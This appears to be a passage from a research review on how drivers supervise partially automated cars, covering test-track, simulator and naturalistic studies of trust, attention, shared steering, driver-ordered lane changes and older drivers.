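Most experiments on high-level commands could not test calibration, because the car made no mistakes. In other experiments, researchers made the automation fail on purpose, usually without a warning, to see which drivers noticed in time. These drivers could correct the car but could not order manoeuvres, so the results show how well people supervise a car that fails, but are only indirect evidence of whether commands would help them.

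### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

In 2018, Victor and colleagues reported experiments on a test track near Gothenburg in which drivers collided with an object they were looking at. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used recordings of 76 of these drivers to time their reactions.

Each driver supervised a Volvo for half an hour while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat helped the researchers simulate highly reliable automation. The researchers had explained that drivers must keep supervising the car and that it would not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got a reminder to watch the road. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

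Then the car ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres away. Drivers had been able to glimpse the object from the top of a rise some eight seconds earlier. Their own car did not brake or warn them, and it would hit the object unless they intervened.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road for the final two seconds, so inattention in those moments can't explain the crashes. About a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Nearly all of these drivers said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

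After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. The times in the table are medians, counted back from the moment the car reached the object.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the object | 21 | 0 |
| First looked surprised | 7.6 s before | 7.3 s before |
| Put hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
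| Began to steer | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |

The four drivers with moderate trust all avoided the object. The two larger groups showed surprise at about the same time, but drivers with high trust waited about 0.8 seconds longer before steering. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that time. The groups apparently differed more in what they expected to happen next than in what they noticed.

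Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the delay occurs because drivers who expect the car to brake let an obstacle ahead grow larger in their view before they act. They cite an experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed silently when the car ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to slow down.

Supervising a car instead of driving it may also delay reactions. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when supervising than when driving.

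The evidence linking trust to crashing is weaker than it appears in the table, because drivers rated their trust after they knew the outcome. Someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may report high trust because it explains why they did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association rather than proof that trust caused the crashes. Behaviour recorded before the event avoids this problem. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, which suggests that they were relying on the car too much well before the automation failed.

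Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not clearly reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with that rule crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26%), and the rule did not make drivers steer reliably earlier. The samples are too small to rule out a benefit, since the results are compatible with anything from a reduction in the crash rate of about 17 percentage points to an increase of about 25. But the nine crashes show that drivers can watch the road with their hands on the wheel and still wait for the car to act.

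This matters for high-level commands because an overtake button also involves the driver without showing them what to expect of the car. Ordering a lane change a minute earlier would not have helped a driver know whether the car could detect a rubbish bag.

### When the driver should do nothing

Waiting for the car to act is sometimes the right choice. *Do you trust me?* (2023) describes a similar event on a test track in Virginia, except that the car avoided the obstacle by itself. The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, first spent about two hours on public roads in a car that switched between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. An experimenter in the back seat simulated the automated driving with a second set of controls.

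The participants' car was travelling on the track at Level 3, at about 72 km/h, when the vehicle ahead braked or swerved to reveal a cardboard box. The participants' car responded by swerving if the other vehicle had braked, and by braking if it had swerved. The manoeuvre was firm but well short of the car's limits.

Only two of the 34 participants with usable video intervened, both by braking safely. Eleven reached for the steering wheel during the manoeuvre. Most participants were already looking at the road when it began, so they did not fail to intervene simply because they missed it.

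The researchers conclude that a couple of hours' experience was enough for most people to trust the car with an evasive manoeuvre. This is plausible, but they did not ask participants about trust. Participants may have done nothing because they could see the car dealing with the box, or because they knew that someone in the back could take control in an emergency, in which case they were trusting a person rather than the automation.

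Unnecessary interventions can also be dangerous. *Do you trust me?* cites a simulator experiment in which drivers intervened in 16% to 26% of critical braking manoeuvres that the car had begun, sometimes causing collisions. An interface that made drivers intervene faster would therefore not improve safety if they intervened at the wrong times.

A driver who always waited for the car to act would have responded correctly in the Virginia experiment and crashed in the Gothenburg one. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the Virginia drivers were at Level 3 and did not have to watch the road. But each experiment presented only one kind of event, so neither could show whether the same driver would wait when the automation was handling the event and intervene when it wasn't. To measure that ability, for example with *d′*, researchers need to present both kinds of event to the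 same drivers.

### How quickly trust recovers

Drivers learn about the car from a failure, but the effect on their trust can be brief. In simulator experiments with a Level 3 car, drivers' trust ratings rose over a series of trouble-free overtakes, dropped after a malfunction and recovered once the car was working again. When drivers had learned beforehand why malfunctions occurred and what the car would do, their trust did not reliably drop.

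These malfunctions were mild. The car announced the problem, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, so drivers saw it handle its own fault safely. If the car failed without warning and nearly hit a motorcycle, the damage to trust might last much longer.

Trust that recovers quickly after a malfunction can still be well calibrated, because one malfunction in many overtakes may be weak evidence of how the car will handle the next. Calibration depends on whether the driver can tell when the fault is likely to return. Suppose reflections from the white side of a truck interfere with the sensors. A driver with well-calibrated trust would soon trust the car again on an open road but remain wary beside white trucks, whereas a driver who had simply forgotten the incident would trust it equally in both places.

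### Steering together or taking turns

IIHS wants lane centring to keep working while the driver steers, so that drivers stay in the habit of steering. The Delft experiment by George and colleagues gives some evidence on whether this helps when the automation fails.

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers. They wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push against their hands. The simulated car drove along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, and participants had no pedals. The traffic ahead moved at 40 km/h, so they had to overtake repeatedly by moving into the oncoming lane.

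On every automated trip, the steering followed a recorded path that would have led to a collision with a motorcycle, and participants got no warning of it. The motorcycle's place in the traffic changed from trip to trip. Participants knew that the automation might cause collisions and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely, but they did not know when that would be.

Each person made four trips with each of two kinds of steering. In haptic shared control, the driver can feel the automation begin to steer towards the motorcycle and can push back on the wheel, and the car's path depends on both forces. In traded control, either the driver or the automation steers, but not both at once. When the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, the automation stopped steering. It gradually resumed after the driver's force had stayed below that level for more than a second.

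The table compares the two. *Time to collision* is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed, so a longer minimum time means a larger safety margin.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference in standard deviations | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Minimum time to collision | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
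| Greatest force the driver used | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 | < 0.001 |

The large difference in reaction time partly reflects how George and colleagues measured it. In traded control, a reaction counted only once the driver turned the wheel hard enough to take over, whereas in shared control it counted as soon as the driver's force opposed the automation's. A driver in shared control who was already steering straight ahead could therefore register a reaction the moment the automation veered off, perhaps before noticing the motorcycle. The count of interventions has the same weakness. Time to collision doesn't depend on these definitions, so it is better evidence that shared control was safer, though the difference was smaller and less certain.

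Shared control helped drivers, but having to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference in the Gothenburg experiment. One likely reason is the type of failure. A driver can feel wrong steering through the wheel, but not a failure to brake for a rubbish bag. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that hands on the wheel might help when a car suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver may counter the movement by reflex. Shared control also required drivers to steer, whereas those in Gothenburg only had to hold the wheel.

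### A stronger feeling of control, a slower reaction

After each trip in Delft, participants rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they felt they had sufficient control over the car. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control (*p* = 0.014), the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected.

Complacency could explain this, if people who feel in control relax and then react late. George and colleagues doubt it because shared control produced both higher ratings of control and faster reactions. But their analysis of reaction times and ratings adjusted for the type of steering, so complacency remains possible. Shared control could make people feel more in control and react faster overall, while people using the same type of steering still reacted later when they felt more in control.

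Their other explanation is that late reactions require larger corrections. Steering sharply away from the motorcycle may feel much more like being in control than an early nudge of the wheel, which a driver may hardly notice. Participants gave their ratings after making the correction, which fits this explanation. The result could also be chance, because the researchers tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour, and about one would be expected to reach *p* < 0.05 by luck.

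Whatever the cause, a high control rating did not indicate that the driver had caught the failure early. Researchers testing an overtake button could therefore not treat a stronger feeling of control as evidence of better supervision.

There was a similar problem with trust. In an exploratory analysis, participants reported more trust with shared control, although the automation was no more trustworthy, since it steered towards a motorcycle on every trip with either type of steering. Participants may have been rating how well they and the car managed together, which would make the higher score more reasonable, but the statement they rated was about trusting the automated vehicle.

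The drivers also felt that the car understood them better when its steering opposed theirs less, although it followed a fixed path regardless of what they wanted. Smooth control can therefore give drivers the false impression that the car is responding to their intentions.

George and colleagues caution that their 24 participants were too few and too similar in background to support general conclusions about drivers. They present the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluating control. They also used deliberately simple versions of both types of steering, without the sounds that might accompany a handover in a real car.

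Participants could not choose whether to overtake and contributed only at the operational level. High-level commands remove most of that contribution. If steering along with the car helped people avoid the motorcycle, a driver who only chooses manoeuvres would lose that benefit. H-Mode's designers tried to avoid this by letting drivers order a manoeuvre and then feel and influence it through the wheel.

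### Showing what the car has missed

Drivers might also catch more failures if they could see what the car had detected. Wang, Yan and colleagues tested this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 people in a Level 2 simulator. A quarter had no special display. The others saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a line showing its planned path, or both, projected onto their view of the road. Half of the participants drove by day and half at night.

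Each person faced six silent failures, in which the car gave no warning of a hazard such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. An attentive driver with a display could notice that a pedestrian had no box around them or that the planned path ran through a hazard. Nobody took over in 32 of the 218 events analysed (about 15%).

That is roughly half the crash rate in Gothenburg, although the two figures measure different things. Participants in the simulator had practised with a failure and then faced a new one every few minutes, so they had much more reason to expect failures than those in Gothenburg.

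The displays affected trust and situation awareness differently.

| Display | Trust, compared with no display | Situation awareness, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | No reliable difference | Higher |
| Planned path | Higher | No reliable difference |
| Both | Higher | No reliable difference |

Showing the planned path raised trust by about 16 points, and the combination raised it by about 21, which are large increases given that the average rating in the experiment was 46. Trust rose even though the car failed in the same six situations whichever display drivers saw. The type of display had no reliable direct effect on whether drivers took over in time.

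Wang and colleagues propose that the displays raised situation awareness, which made a successful takeover more likely. Their statistical model fits this account, but it can't rule out that success raised the awareness ratings instead. Participants rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, and those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have rated themselves as more aware because they had succeeded.

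The experiment had only 12 people for each display, so it could also have missed a direct benefit. If the planned path did help drivers catch failures, some extra trust in the car and its display together would be justified. Judging this would also require knowing how often drivers took over needlessly. The researchers classed takeovers outside the six events as errors, but the outcomes they compared were successful takeovers and how early people made them.

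Driving conditions mattered more than the display. At night, people took over successfully less often and with about 0.6 seconds less to spare, and they trusted the car less. The automation failed in the same way in daylight and darkness, but drivers were worse at catching its failures in the dark, so relying on it less at night would have been sensible.

A display of the objects the car has detected might work well with high-level commands. Before ordering an overtake, a driver could check the car's perception as well as the traffic, for example by looking for a box around a motorcycle in the next lane. But this check would not cover another motorcycle that arrived after the order, and a box shows only that the car has detected something, not that it will respond correctly.

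### Giving orders to a car that may fail

None of these experiments compares how many failures drivers miss with and without high-level commands. Walch and colleagues came closest. Their drivers sometimes approved overtakes at the wrong time, but these were the drivers' own mistakes rather than automation failures they had to catch.

Ordering an overtake gives a driver a reason to look at the next lane, which improves the chance of seeing a motorcycle that the car has missed. But when the car accepts the order and starts to move, the driver may take this as a sign that it has checked the lane. In Gothenburg, what drivers expected the car to do seemed to matter more than where they were looking, so an accepted order could strengthen the wrong expectation just when the driver needs to doubt the car.

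Commands might also be useful after a driver has noticed a failure. A driver who sees that the car has not detected a rubbish bag ahead could order a lane change instead of grabbing the wheel. This would work if the car could still tell that the next lane was free. If it had also failed to detect a motorcycle in that lane, obeying the order would cause a worse crash. The driver would therefore have to work out, in about three seconds, which part of the automation had failed.

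Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that drivers' reactions to steering failures depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the driver had to think about. Their model predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible situations. A driver who is choosing the next manoeuvre has more to think about than one who is only watching, so the timing of a failure could determine whether giving commands appears to help or harm. A fair test would include failures while the driver is choosing, while the car is carrying out the command, and long after it has finished.

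Such a test would have to be large. Suppose that 28% of drivers without commands crash, as in Gothenburg, and that commands halve this to 14%. With one surprise failure per driver, researchers would need about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer people by repeating the failures, as in Delft, but drivers who have already met several failures expect the next one, so the results would apply less well to owners whose cars have worked perfectly for months.

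## What drivers of partially automated cars do and say

Drivers in an experiment usually encounter a failure within hours, whereas owners may drive for months without a serious one, with only the car to remind them to keep watching. Researchers have filmed people using partial automation in everyday driving and asked owners when and why they trust it. One of these studies recorded both lane changes that drivers requested and lane changes that the car started itself.

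### Attention over the first month

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues filmed 29 people from the Boston area, who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks in place of their own car. Drivers using Volvo's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, are supposed to keep at least one hand on the wheel. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by the version they used. The table shows the share of time on motorways and similar roads that drivers spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

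| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B spent less time on activities other than driving when they used Pilot Assist than when they drove without it, but by the end of the month they spent more. This is consistent with being careful with an unfamiliar system and then relaxing. Drivers in group C were busy with something else almost a third of the time from the beginning.

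The evidence for a rise in the first two groups comes from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so 24.7% of that time is about nine minutes across ten people. Nearly all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, and a single meal by one driver could account for much of it. Group C provides firmer evidence, with almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist. But its members did more motorway driving than the others. Their training had also emphasised the benefits of the system, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Any of these differences, or the new software, could explain why they were so relaxed so early.

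Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone may turn it on to eat a sandwich they would otherwise have eaten while driving manually. Part of the difference between the two modes could therefore come from drivers moving their distractions to the automated stretches, where distraction may be less dangerous.

Hands-free driving varied even more. With Pilot Assist on, group A had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two, while group B almost never let go. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a similar decline in attention over a month, but it is based on an earlier analysis of group A, so it is not independent evidence.

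In a trial reported in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car monitored their attention only by detecting slight turns of the wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a reminder, which drivers could clear by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or moving a dial. The drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every five kilometres, and had at least one hand on the wheel for roughly half of them.

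Between the first and the fourth week, the rate of reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated into stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. They had learned to answer the reminder quickly and go back to what they were doing, so the fall in escalations did not mean that they were more attentive. Drivers differed a great deal, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot.

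This is the problem Bainbridge saw with the operator's log, observed here in drivers. Nudging the wheel is not quite like confirming a lane change, though, because the nudge doesn't decide anything. A driver who confirms a bad lane change will soon be in the wrong lane or too close to another car.

### Who checks the mirrors

IIHS argues that drivers who must start a lane change have a reason to look at the traffic. *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes* (Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser, 2024) offers a test of this argument in everyday driving. The researchers gave 12 drivers in the Washington, D.C. area a car with Super Cruise for ten days. The drivers requested 188 lane changes, and the car started another 510 by itself.

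Drivers checked a mirror or looked over their shoulder for nearly all the lane changes the car completed, and they kept doing so as they gained experience. The number and length of these glances did not differ reliably between Super Cruise and manual driving. So drivers looked even when the car had decided to change lanes, which is some evidence against the idea that they check only if they ordered the lane change themselves.

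That evidence is limited. Ten days may be too short to show a decline in attention, since in the Volvo trial the first two groups became less attentive only in the second half of the month. Super Cruise also uses a camera to check whether the driver is facing the road, so the drivers were not entirely free to stop looking. And the number of glances doesn't show whether they came early enough to be useful. A driver who orders a lane change can check before it starts, while one who is surprised by it may look only after it has started, with less time to stop it.

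In *Visual Attention Patterns in Automated and Manual Lane Change Maneuvers*, Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2023) examined 2,473 motorway lane changes in Teslas, some manual and some that the car carried out when the driver prompted it. Drivers looked at the next lane and over their shoulder more often before and during manual lane changes than prompted ones, a difference that Llaneras and colleagues did not find.

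The two studies may disagree because the Tesla study had far more lane changes, which gave it a better chance of detecting a difference. The cars also monitored their drivers differently. Or drivers may have asked the Tesla to change lanes mainly when the road was quiet and there was less to check. In Franz's simulator, drivers who gave commands spent more time looking in the mirrors than when they drove manually. This seems to contradict Noonan and colleagues, but Franz counted glances over the whole drive. A driver with free hands could look in the mirrors more often in general and still check less carefully when changing lanes.

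Many drivers who could have the car change lanes preferred to do it themselves. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022), a study from MIT, covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers over 691 hours. They changed lanes manually more often than they had the car do it, even though they drove with Autopilot more than without it on the roads studied. This supports Siebert and colleagues' warning that people might use their joystick much less without a recorded message telling them to. Laboratory results from drivers who had to use a command may therefore apply to only a fraction of real lane changes.

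None of these studies randomly assigned which lane changes the driver ordered. Drivers ordered them to pass someone or reach an exit, and the car started its own when its software's criteria were met, so the surrounding traffic probably differed between the two kinds. A manufacturer could run a much better test by using a software setting to require driver confirmation in randomly chosen weeks and let the car act alone in the others. It could then compare how early the same drivers looked and how often they stopped a bad lane change.

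### How much driving owners hand over

Drivers in the Volvo trial used the Pilot Assist automation sparingly, for about 7% of the recorded time in group A, 10% in group B and 35% in group C. They used it only on motorways and similar roads, where it works best. Tesla's FSD also handles city streets, so its owners can use it for much more of their driving.

How much of their driving people leave to the system is poorly documented. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that some owners use FSD for 95% of their trips, but the figure comes from one Uber driver in San Francisco, who estimated that he or she relied on the system about 95% of the time. According to NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026), Tesla had more than 1.7 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. More people therefore have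 access to the system, and those who pay every month presumably use it, but the subscription count doesn't measure how much of their driving they do with it.

Even a precise figure for how much of the driving owners hand over to the car would not show whether they rely on it appropriately. An owner who hands over 95% of the driving and takes back the 5% that needs a human driver is better calibrated than one who hands over half of it at random.

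Heavy users can also lose track of whether the system is driving. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used FSD for years. He told reporters in August 2026 that he had wrongly assumed the system was on, bent down to pick up his phone and veered into oncoming traffic. Hock and colleagues saw the same mode confusion in their simulator. Shanahan's crash shows that drivers with years of experience can make this mistake, but not how common it is.

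### What Tesla drivers say about trust

Cameras can't record why an owner looked away or stepped in. Nordhoff and colleagues conducted the largest set of interviews on this, speaking by video call to 103 people testing an early version of Tesla's FSD. They recruited the drivers through social media, so the group probably has a higher share of enthusiasts than Tesla's customers as a whole. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises what the drivers reported. Some deliberately used the system in ways Tesla forbids, and found the check for hands on the wheel easy to get around. Others used it in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or didn't know its limits.

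These are different failures, and better information would help only with the second. Mukherjee and colleagues blame over-trust and misuse mainly on design and regulation rather than on reckless individuals. That is fair for drivers who misunderstood the system, but less so for those who knew the rule and got around it. Another paper from the same interviews, by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, takes its title from a driver who admitted to over-trusting Autopilot and using it "too liberally". Drivers can apparently keep relying on a car too much even when they recognise that they are doing so.

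Suryana and colleagues reread 99 of the interviews to see whether drivers trusted the car when it did what they wanted. The table gives the total number of remarks they found about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

| What the driver expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
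| Did not trust the car | 1 | 9 |

All 37 remarks about feeling unsafe were about a car that had not done what the driver wanted, as were nine of the ten about lacking trust. The method produces some of this pattern. People who say that a car made them feel unsafe usually explain why by describing something it did wrong, and the researchers took both the feeling and its cause from the same few sentences. They also had no recordings of the drives, so they couldn't check whether a manoeuvre that felt unsafe was unsafe.

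The exceptions were 13 remarks in which drivers felt safe even though the car had not followed their wishes. Some thought the car knew better. One driver recalled it moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster about ten seconds later, and said this happened too often to be a coincidence. That may be true, but a driver impressed by the successes may forget the times when the lane was no faster.

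Others felt safe because they could easily take over. One driver said they stepped in whenever they felt unsafe or even uncertain, and had grown more comfortable the more they drove. This supports the theory that people are more willing to rely on a car they can correct, but the interviews can't show how many mistakes such drivers would catch.

One of the few first-hand accounts of how confirmation affects trust concerns lane changes. A driver had not trusted Autopilot to change lanes because it often ended up in the wrong one. Later the driver "let it tell me when to change lanes and I just confirmed it", and called the journey the smoothest they had ever taken. Suryana and colleagues think the driver's trust grew because the driver knew what the car was about to do and could approve it.

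Du and colleagues found lower trust ratings when a car asked permission, perhaps because their simulated car never made a mistake. The Tesla driver knew that the car chose bad lanes and could reject them when asked to confirm. But this account is one person's recollection, and the software may have improved at the same time. The driver had also become more confident in the car's lane changes by then, so trust may have come before the habit of confirming.

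The same driver still did not trust the car to join a main road, because it crept forward and sometimes started to pull out when the gap was small. Trust in one manoeuvre had not spread to another, an example of the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. Another driver did not want to be asked, saying that they didn't want to be bothered with changing lanes and that the car would do it properly.

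### The workarounds of professional safety drivers

Companies that test automated vehicles employ safety drivers to sit behind the wheel and prevent crashes. These drivers see many more failures than owners do. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study by Chu and colleagues, who interviewed 26 safety drivers. Because the software was faulty and unpredictable, the drivers steered or braked in anticipation of trouble, took over early, and relied heavily on what colleagues had told them about the vehicle's weaknesses.

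The drivers had evidently learned from experience where not to rely on the car, as calibrated trust requires. They applied this knowledge mostly at the operational level, using the wheel and pedals. This is a point in favour of H-Mode, which keeps the wheel in use during a manoeuvre.

A driver who always takes over before a difficult junction never finds out whether the car could now manage it. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite Stilgoe's argument that such workarounds hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators, because the failure never happens and the car looks more reliable than it is. Figures from owners' cars can overstate reliability in the same way, since a record of millions of safe lane changes includes those that the driver corrected.

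Owners are unlikely to fully adopt these habits. Safety drivers are paid to expect failures and can ask colleagues about recent ones, while owners learn mostly by using a car that usually works.

### Wanting control

People usually say they want more control when researchers ask them. *Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability* presents an internet survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,010 American drivers. According to IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, these drivers overwhelmingly preferred lane changes started by the driver to ones started by the car. More of them also preferred hands-on versions of the technology than preferred hands-free versions.

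This is good evidence of what people would like to buy, but it doesn't show that giving the order is safer. In the experiment by Kuribayashi and colleagues, drivers liked the button best but performed worst with it. Preferences may also change with use, as they perhaps did for the Tesla owner who couldn't be bothered with lane changes.

Drivers' habits may matter as much as their preferences. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers used to systems that let them steer with the automation. This agrees with the Delft experiment, in which people kept a larger safety margin when they and the automation steered together. But everyone at Delft tried both kinds of steering, while owners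 choose their cars. People who like to stay involved may prefer a car that lets them, so the system may not have caused the difference IIHS found.

If the desire for control is a stable personality trait, it might predict who would reject automated cars. Psychologists measure this trait with a questionnaire of 20 statements, such as "I enjoy having control over my own destiny." *Acceptance of automated vehicles* (Weigl, Nees and colleagues, 2022) compared people's scores with their acceptance of self-driving cars in two surveys.

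The correlation between wanting control and accepting self-driving cars was 0.13 among 114 Germans and −0.07 among 601 Americans, and neither differed reliably from zero. With a shortened acceptance questionnaire, the German correlation rose to 0.21, which did differ reliably from zero. Contrary to expectation, the Germans who wanted more control accepted self-driving cars slightly more. The American sample was large enough to make a strong negative correlation very unlikely.

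Yet people who reject automated cars often give loss of control as the reason. Weigl and colleagues cite two research projects in which some interviewees said this, but the survey that followed found no link between the desire for control and acceptance. One possible explanation is that wanting control over one's life differs from wanting control over a car, so someone who likes to plan the day may be happy to let the car drive. People may also mention control when their real worry is a crash. The American survey defined a self-driving car as one that needs no human help, so it can't show whether people with a strong desire for control would value an overtake button.

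In *Information vs situation*, Tanevska and Winkle (2025) studied how much autonomy people would give a car in particular situations. They showed 206 drivers a series of pictures online and asked them to imagine sitting in the driver's seat. In one story, another car cut in on a motorway. In the other, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street because of a school that the driver couldn't yet see. After each picture, participants chose what they would do, from checking their phone to taking the wheel, and the researchers converted each choice into an SAE level from 0 to 3. Because participants chose the car's level of autonomy themselves, the study can't show how that level would affect their trust.

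The researchers varied the information participants saw: half saw only navigation and speed, and the others saw everything the car was processing and what it planned to do. On the motorway, the second group trusted the car somewhat more. But the extra information reliably changed the level of autonomy participants chose in only one of the six scenes, when the car slowed down for no visible reason. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' Level 2 simulator, displaying the car's planned path raised trust but did not reliably change whether people took over in time.

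*I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), a preliminary report on the same study, found that people who trusted the car more also gave it more autonomy, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, and a general liking for technology could produce both. The title quotes one of the 14 participants who added comments. Another wrote that the car was doing what it should but that they would be happier knowing they could take over. These comments show that some people want a way to intervene, but not that having one would make them trust the car more or use it more sensibly.

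### Older drivers

For some owners, the alternative to automation is to stop driving. NPR's November 2026 report describes Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old in the mountains outside Denver who tells a Tesla where to go, presses a button and barely touches the wheel or pedals. She had had several minor collisions and then a serious crash while turning left. She was sceptical of FSD until she saw that its driving was "safer than what I would do."

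She is comparing her trust in the car with her confidence in her own driving, as Lee and Moray described, and her reasoning may well be correct. In an invented example, a car handles 90 of 100 difficult situations. An older driver would handle 80 of them manually and would catch only one of the car's ten mistakes. This driver supervises the car poorly but should still rely on it, because doing so gives 91 good outcomes instead of 80. A younger driver who would catch equally few mistakes but handle 95 situations manually should not rely on the car.

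But nine failures still go uncaught in this example. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS told NPR that older drivers might not be ready or able to take control in an emergency. Tesla claims FSD is up to nine times safer than human driving. Bryan Reimer of MIT says nobody outside the company can verify this from the data it releases. Even if the claim is true on average, that average includes drivers who intervene in time, so it would overstate the benefit for someone who can't.

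Drivers can also need the automation most when they are least able to supervise it. Carscoops mentions Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night and says the car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. She has the most to gain from the automation after dark, when she is also least likely to notice a pedestrian it has missed. In the simulator study by Wang and colleagues, even people without such an impairment caught fewer of the car's failures at night.

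NPR's report and Carscoops' article describe individuals, and owners who had a bad experience or gave up driving are less likely to appear in such stories. The stories still show why high-level commands appeal to this group. Choosing a destination doesn't require quick reactions or good night vision, so a person can keep doing it long after steering and braking have become difficult. At Level 2, however, the driver must still be able to react quickly, see well at night, steer and brake.
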